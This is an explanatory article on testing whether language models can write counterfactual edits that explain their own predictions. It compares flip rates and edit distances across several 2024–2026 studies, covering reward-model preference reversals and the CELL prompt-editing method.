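The simplest way to get a label is to tell the model to answer with one of the allowed labels and nothing else. A program then strips punctuation and discards any answer that isn't on the list. If the model's logits for the next token are available, the program can instead apply softmax to the logits of the allowed answers alone, such as "yes" and "no". The resulting probability lets a search detect progress before the label changes. However, this method ignores answers such as "Certainly". It also works poorly for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the final probabilities depend on whatever reasoning the model wrote.

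Sampling can also make an edit appear to flip a label when it had no effect. Suppose a model labels an unedited review positive in 80% of runs and negative in 20%. Two runs on the same text then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so a test with one run before and one after editing would show a flip rate of 32% even if the edit did nothing. Running both texts several times and comparing the shares of each label avoids this error. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes most of the variation, but it also hides the difference between a review that is 51% likely to be labeled positive and one that is 99% likely.

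### The self-explanation test

When a model writes an edit to explain its own prediction, researchers usually test it in three steps:

1. The model labels the original text.
2. The model receives a contrast label and edits the text so that its own answer would be that label.
3. The model labels the edited text in a new conversation, without the earlier messages.

The new conversation matters because the instruction in step 2 names the contrast label. If that instruction is still in the context, the model can repeat the label regardless of what the edited text contains, which would raise the success rate. It can also repeat its original answer, which would lower it.

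*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, from February 2025, gives the example of a school maths problem. Someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, then adds enough brownies to triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and enough gummy worms to double the total. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered that the final weight was 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first amount to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the changed problem is 22, and when the model was given that problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

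The researchers tested seven models on six tasks: solving maths problems, making hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan, predicting income from census descriptions, classifying the sentiment of financial posts, classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), and identifying the logical relation between two sentences. They chose the contrast label at random. For maths, they created it by adding a random number from 1 to 10 to the model's original answer.

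The table shows flip rates at temperature 0, as percentages of usable edits. In each cell, the left number was measured in a new conversation and the right number with the earlier conversation in context.

| Model | Decisions | Income | Financial posts | SST-2 | Sentence pairs | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 / 9 | 6 / 19 | 65 / 35 | 42 / 32 | 61 / 45 | 4 / 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 / 77 | 67 / 99 | 88 / 71 | 94 / 86 | 87 / 69 | 13 / 61 |
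| Mistral 7B | 86 / 73 | 68 / 99 | 82 / 94 | 84 / 82 | 58 / 86 | 6 / 52 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 / 90 | 53 / 99 | 82 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 84 / 98 | 0 / 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 86 / 97 | 98 / 100 | 91 / 91 | 2 / 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 92 | 99 / 99 | 23 / 29 | 6 / 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84 / 66 | 34 / 50 | 77 / 96 | 92 / 54 | 72 / 95 | 3 / 54 |

Leaving the earlier conversation in view raised the flip rate in 25 of the 42 cases and lowered it in 13. The clearest inflation was in maths, where none of Mistral Small's edits produced the target number in new conversations, but 86% did with the earlier messages in view. The model was apparently repeating the number it had been told to aim for. The low maths results are probably also due to the prompt, which asked for a final number without any working and so made multi-step arithmetic harder.

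Gemma 2 9B often failed to produce an edit. Only 16% of its attempts on the decision task were usable, so its 37% success rate amounts to about 6% of the inputs. The paper states that smaller models tend to succeed more often, but in its own results the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons within the same family, and the smaller one in five.

Many successful edits were large. Their average edit distance was 42% to 80% of the longer text's length on SST-2, depending on the model, 34% to 57% on financial posts and 29% to 45% on sentence pairs. Income edits were often smaller, at 9% for Llama 3.3 70B and 5% for Mistral Small.

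A different prompt asked the models to list the words behind their answer and change only those, as little as possible. In new conversations, this lowered the flip rate in 25 of 35 cases outside maths. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate on decisions, for example, fell from 90% to 47%. The edits were not reliably smaller either. The same model's distance on sentence pairs rose from 38% to 77%.

The researchers report a large improvement for Mistral Small on maths, from 0% to 74%, but this is probably an error. At temperature 0, their table gives 74% for new conversations and 1% with the earlier messages in view, while the same test at temperature 0.5 gave 1% and 67%. The first two numbers appear to be swapped.

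### Asking for the smallest edit

Edit distance measures how large an edit is, but not whether a smaller one would have worked. To check this, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, described people and houses using only two to four features and asked each model to label every possible combination. For any input, they could then look up the nearest one that received the other label.

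The three tasks were to predict from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000 (1,920 combinations), from size and room counts whether a house costs over $1.5 million (1,600), and from four medical features whether a patient has heart disease (1,936). The distance between two inputs with p features is

d(z, z′) = (1/p) · Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

House sizes range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so reducing the size from 10,000 to 9,500 gives a distance of (500/9,500)/4, or about 0.013. The excess distance is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the nearest input with the other label.

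Mayne and colleagues used two prompts. The plain prompt asked for a revision that would change the model's answer. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. Each cell in this table shows the flip rate in per cent, followed by the average excess distance of the successful edits.

| Model | Income, plain | Income, minimal | Houses, plain | Houses, minimal | Heart, plain | Heart, minimal |
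|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 / 0.15 | 50 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.32 | 15 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.19 | 32 / 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 0.14 | 15 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.41 | 10 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.30 | 25 / 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 / 0.11 | 11 / 0.01 | 92 / 0.35 | 13 / 0.01 | 94 / 0.41 | 34 / 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 / 0.06 | 10 / 0.01 | 78 / 0.30 | 21 / 0.03 | 91 / 0.30 | 25 / 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 0.11 | 67 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.37 | 18 / 0.07 | 100 / 0.47 | 23 / 0.07 |
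| GPT-4.1 | 99 / 0.15 | 52 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.38 | 19 / 0.05 | 100 / 0.34 | 19 / 0.01 |
| o3 | 100 / 0.16 | 50 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.42 | 40 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.50 | 32 / 0.02 |

The plain prompt changed about 97% of the answers on average, but often with crude edits. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. Such an edit shows almost nothing about where the model's answer changes. The minimal prompt changed only about 28% of the answers. Its low excess distances are partly a selection effect, because a tiny edit succeeds only when the original input is already close to the point where the answer changes. The models found one of the nearest successful inputs 2.9% of the time with the plain prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one.

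#### Why the minimal edits fail

Unstable answers don't explain most of the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and ran Llama 3.3 70B on each version at temperature 1. Its answers varied only in a narrow region around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under every wording. The main tests gave similar results at temperature 1.

Difficulty with the distance formula is at most part of the problem. When the models had to pick the nearest of four inputs, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%, so difficulty with the formula may have been part of the problem for them.

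The more likely cause is that the models can't predict their own answers well enough. In 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to predict them. The model relied on general assumptions, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. They then told it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits before choosing one. This raised the flip rate on houses only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose too.

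A program can run the model instead of relying on self-prediction. The plain prompt nearly always gives a working edit, so the program could start from that edit, move each value back towards the original, and check the answer in a new conversation each time. This is the same idea as undoing unnecessary word changes.

### Why the results differ

The two 2025 studies both asked models whether a US resident in 2018 earned more than $50,000, but their results seem to conflict. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer for 100% of inputs in Mayne and colleagues' test but only 67% in the earlier study. For DeepSeek-R1 32B, the rates were 89% and 34%. Gemma 2 27B did well in both.

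The most likely reason is the amount of information in the input. Mayne and colleagues gave only age and education, so changing both replaced all the evidence. The earlier study used fuller census descriptions, with details such as occupation, and the models left most of the text alone, so the remaining details could still support the original answer. Mayne and colleagues also listed the allowed values, which made extreme edits easy to find.

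The two studies also measure size differently. Changing an age from 60 to 25 alters very little text but covers a large part of the possible range. An edit can therefore have a small text distance and a large excess distance.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether larger models do better, using ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On sentence pairs, it rose from 20% to 89% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. The flip rate increased by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

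Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between general ability and success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and size may matter mainly below that. Larger models may also be better at writing edits that work but no better at finding the smallest ones, which Kalyvas and colleagues didn't test.

In one version of their study, the model labelled and edited the text in a single conversation, then labelled the edited text in a new one. This version had the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings, so seeing its earlier answer may help a model write the edit. That answer doesn't inflate the flip rate, because the model can't see it when labelling the edited text.

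Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking a model to identify important words first makes its edits less faithful. Their results support this only in comparison with the single-conversation version. Compared with the plain prompt, listing words raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and raised the average slightly, from 61.8% to 62.9%. The edits also overlapped more with words that people had marked as evidence, which makes them look more sensible but doesn't show that the model relied on those words.

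This study dates from September 2026, but its models are from 2024. The newest models in the other two studies, GPT-4.1 and o3, came out in April 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Reversing a reward model's preference

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a network that scores how good a response is. For a prompt x and response y, it returns a number r(x, y). The number means little on its own, but the difference between two scores gives the probability that the model prefers response y₁ to y₂:

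P(y₁ preferred) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) treats the reward model's preference between two responses as the label. If the model prefers y₊ to y₋, an edit succeeds when it lowers the score of y₊ below that of y₋, or raises the score of y₋ above that of y₊. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, an edit that lowers the preferred response's score to 1.2 fails, and one that lowers it to 0.3 succeeds. The reward model returns a score instead of generated text, so sampling isn't a problem.

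GPT-4o writes the edits. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity or verbosity, it identifies the relevant words and makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better on that attribute. Jiang and colleagues compared this with Polyjuice and with GPT-4o edits that had no set direction. The table shows how often at least one of the 15 edits reversed the preference, first for edits to the preferred response and then for edits to the rejected one. The results cover three reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters.

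| Responses | Attribute edits | Polyjuice | Undirected edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness data | 76% / 85% | 74% / 40% | 64% / 38% |
| Helpfulness data | 81% / 98% | 97% / 14% | 84% / 23% |
| HelpSteer2, long responses | 83% / 39% | not tested | 86% / 5% |

The attribute edits had a clear advantage only on rejected responses. Almost any change can make a good response worse, but improving a bad one takes a deliberate edit, and the other methods had no instruction to improve anything. The attribute edits were also not very small, with an average word-level distance above 0.6 on the two datasets of short responses.

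Counting how often edits to each attribute reverse the reward model's preference shows how sensitive the model is to that attribute. One of the three models was especially sensitive to edits that made responses more harmful, and it was the only one trained on the harmlessness data. This supports the method, although an edit aimed at one attribute can also change others. For example, making a response vaguer may make it shorter as well as less helpful.

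The edits also exposed faults in the same model. It scored a refusal above a response that helped the user bet on dog fights, but making the refusal disrespectful raised its score. Adding details on how to identify winning dogs also raised the helpful response's score, in one case above the refusal's. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two models with 8 billion parameters.

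### Editing a prompt to change a free-text response

Many prompts ask for an essay or advice, so there is no fixed set of labels. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the label with a score for how the new response differs from the old one. For an original prompt x₀, their method looks for the x that solves

minimise f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here f is the number of replacements in the prompt, g is the chosen score and δ is a threshold. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B gave an informative answer about its job only after the edit replaced "worst" with "most important" in the question.

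The explanation depends heavily on the choice of g. Luss and colleagues propose three versions:

- **Contradiction:** a separate model estimates how likely the new response is to contradict the old one, minus the likelihood that the old one contradicts itself.
- **Preference:** a separate model compares how helpful the two responses are.
- **Word overlap:** the score is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the BLEU score between the prompts and b is the BLEU score between the responses.

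The preference score can reward a change of subject. If an edit turns a question about bread into one about cake, the new response will be less helpful for the original question, but this explains little. The overlap score has a similar weakness, since an unrelated prompt with an unrelated response scores 0.8, close to the 0.9 for a close edit with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. With either score, the limit on replacements has to keep the edit informative.

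The simpler of the two search methods extends CAT's word-by-word approach and uses T5 to generate the replacements. Each round tries replacing every piece of the prompt that hasn't changed yet, so a prompt of n pieces takes up to n(n + 1)/2 responses, which is 210 for 20 pieces but 125,250 for 500. The main method, CELL, therefore sets a fixed limit on the number of responses. It tries changes to both the original prompt and earlier edits, keeps the most promising ones, and uses more responses on each as their number shrinks.

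Luss and colleagues report that CELL produced far more contradictory responses than asking Llama 3.1 8B to edit the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours CELL, because CELL chose its edits using a contradiction model, and a model of the same type judged the responses.

Random sampling is a bigger problem here than with fixed labels, because two responses to the same prompt can differ in content as well as wording. A useful control is to run the original prompt several times and calculate g between the responses. If g often reaches the threshold without any edit, an edit that reaches it may have succeeded by chance rather than because of the changed words.
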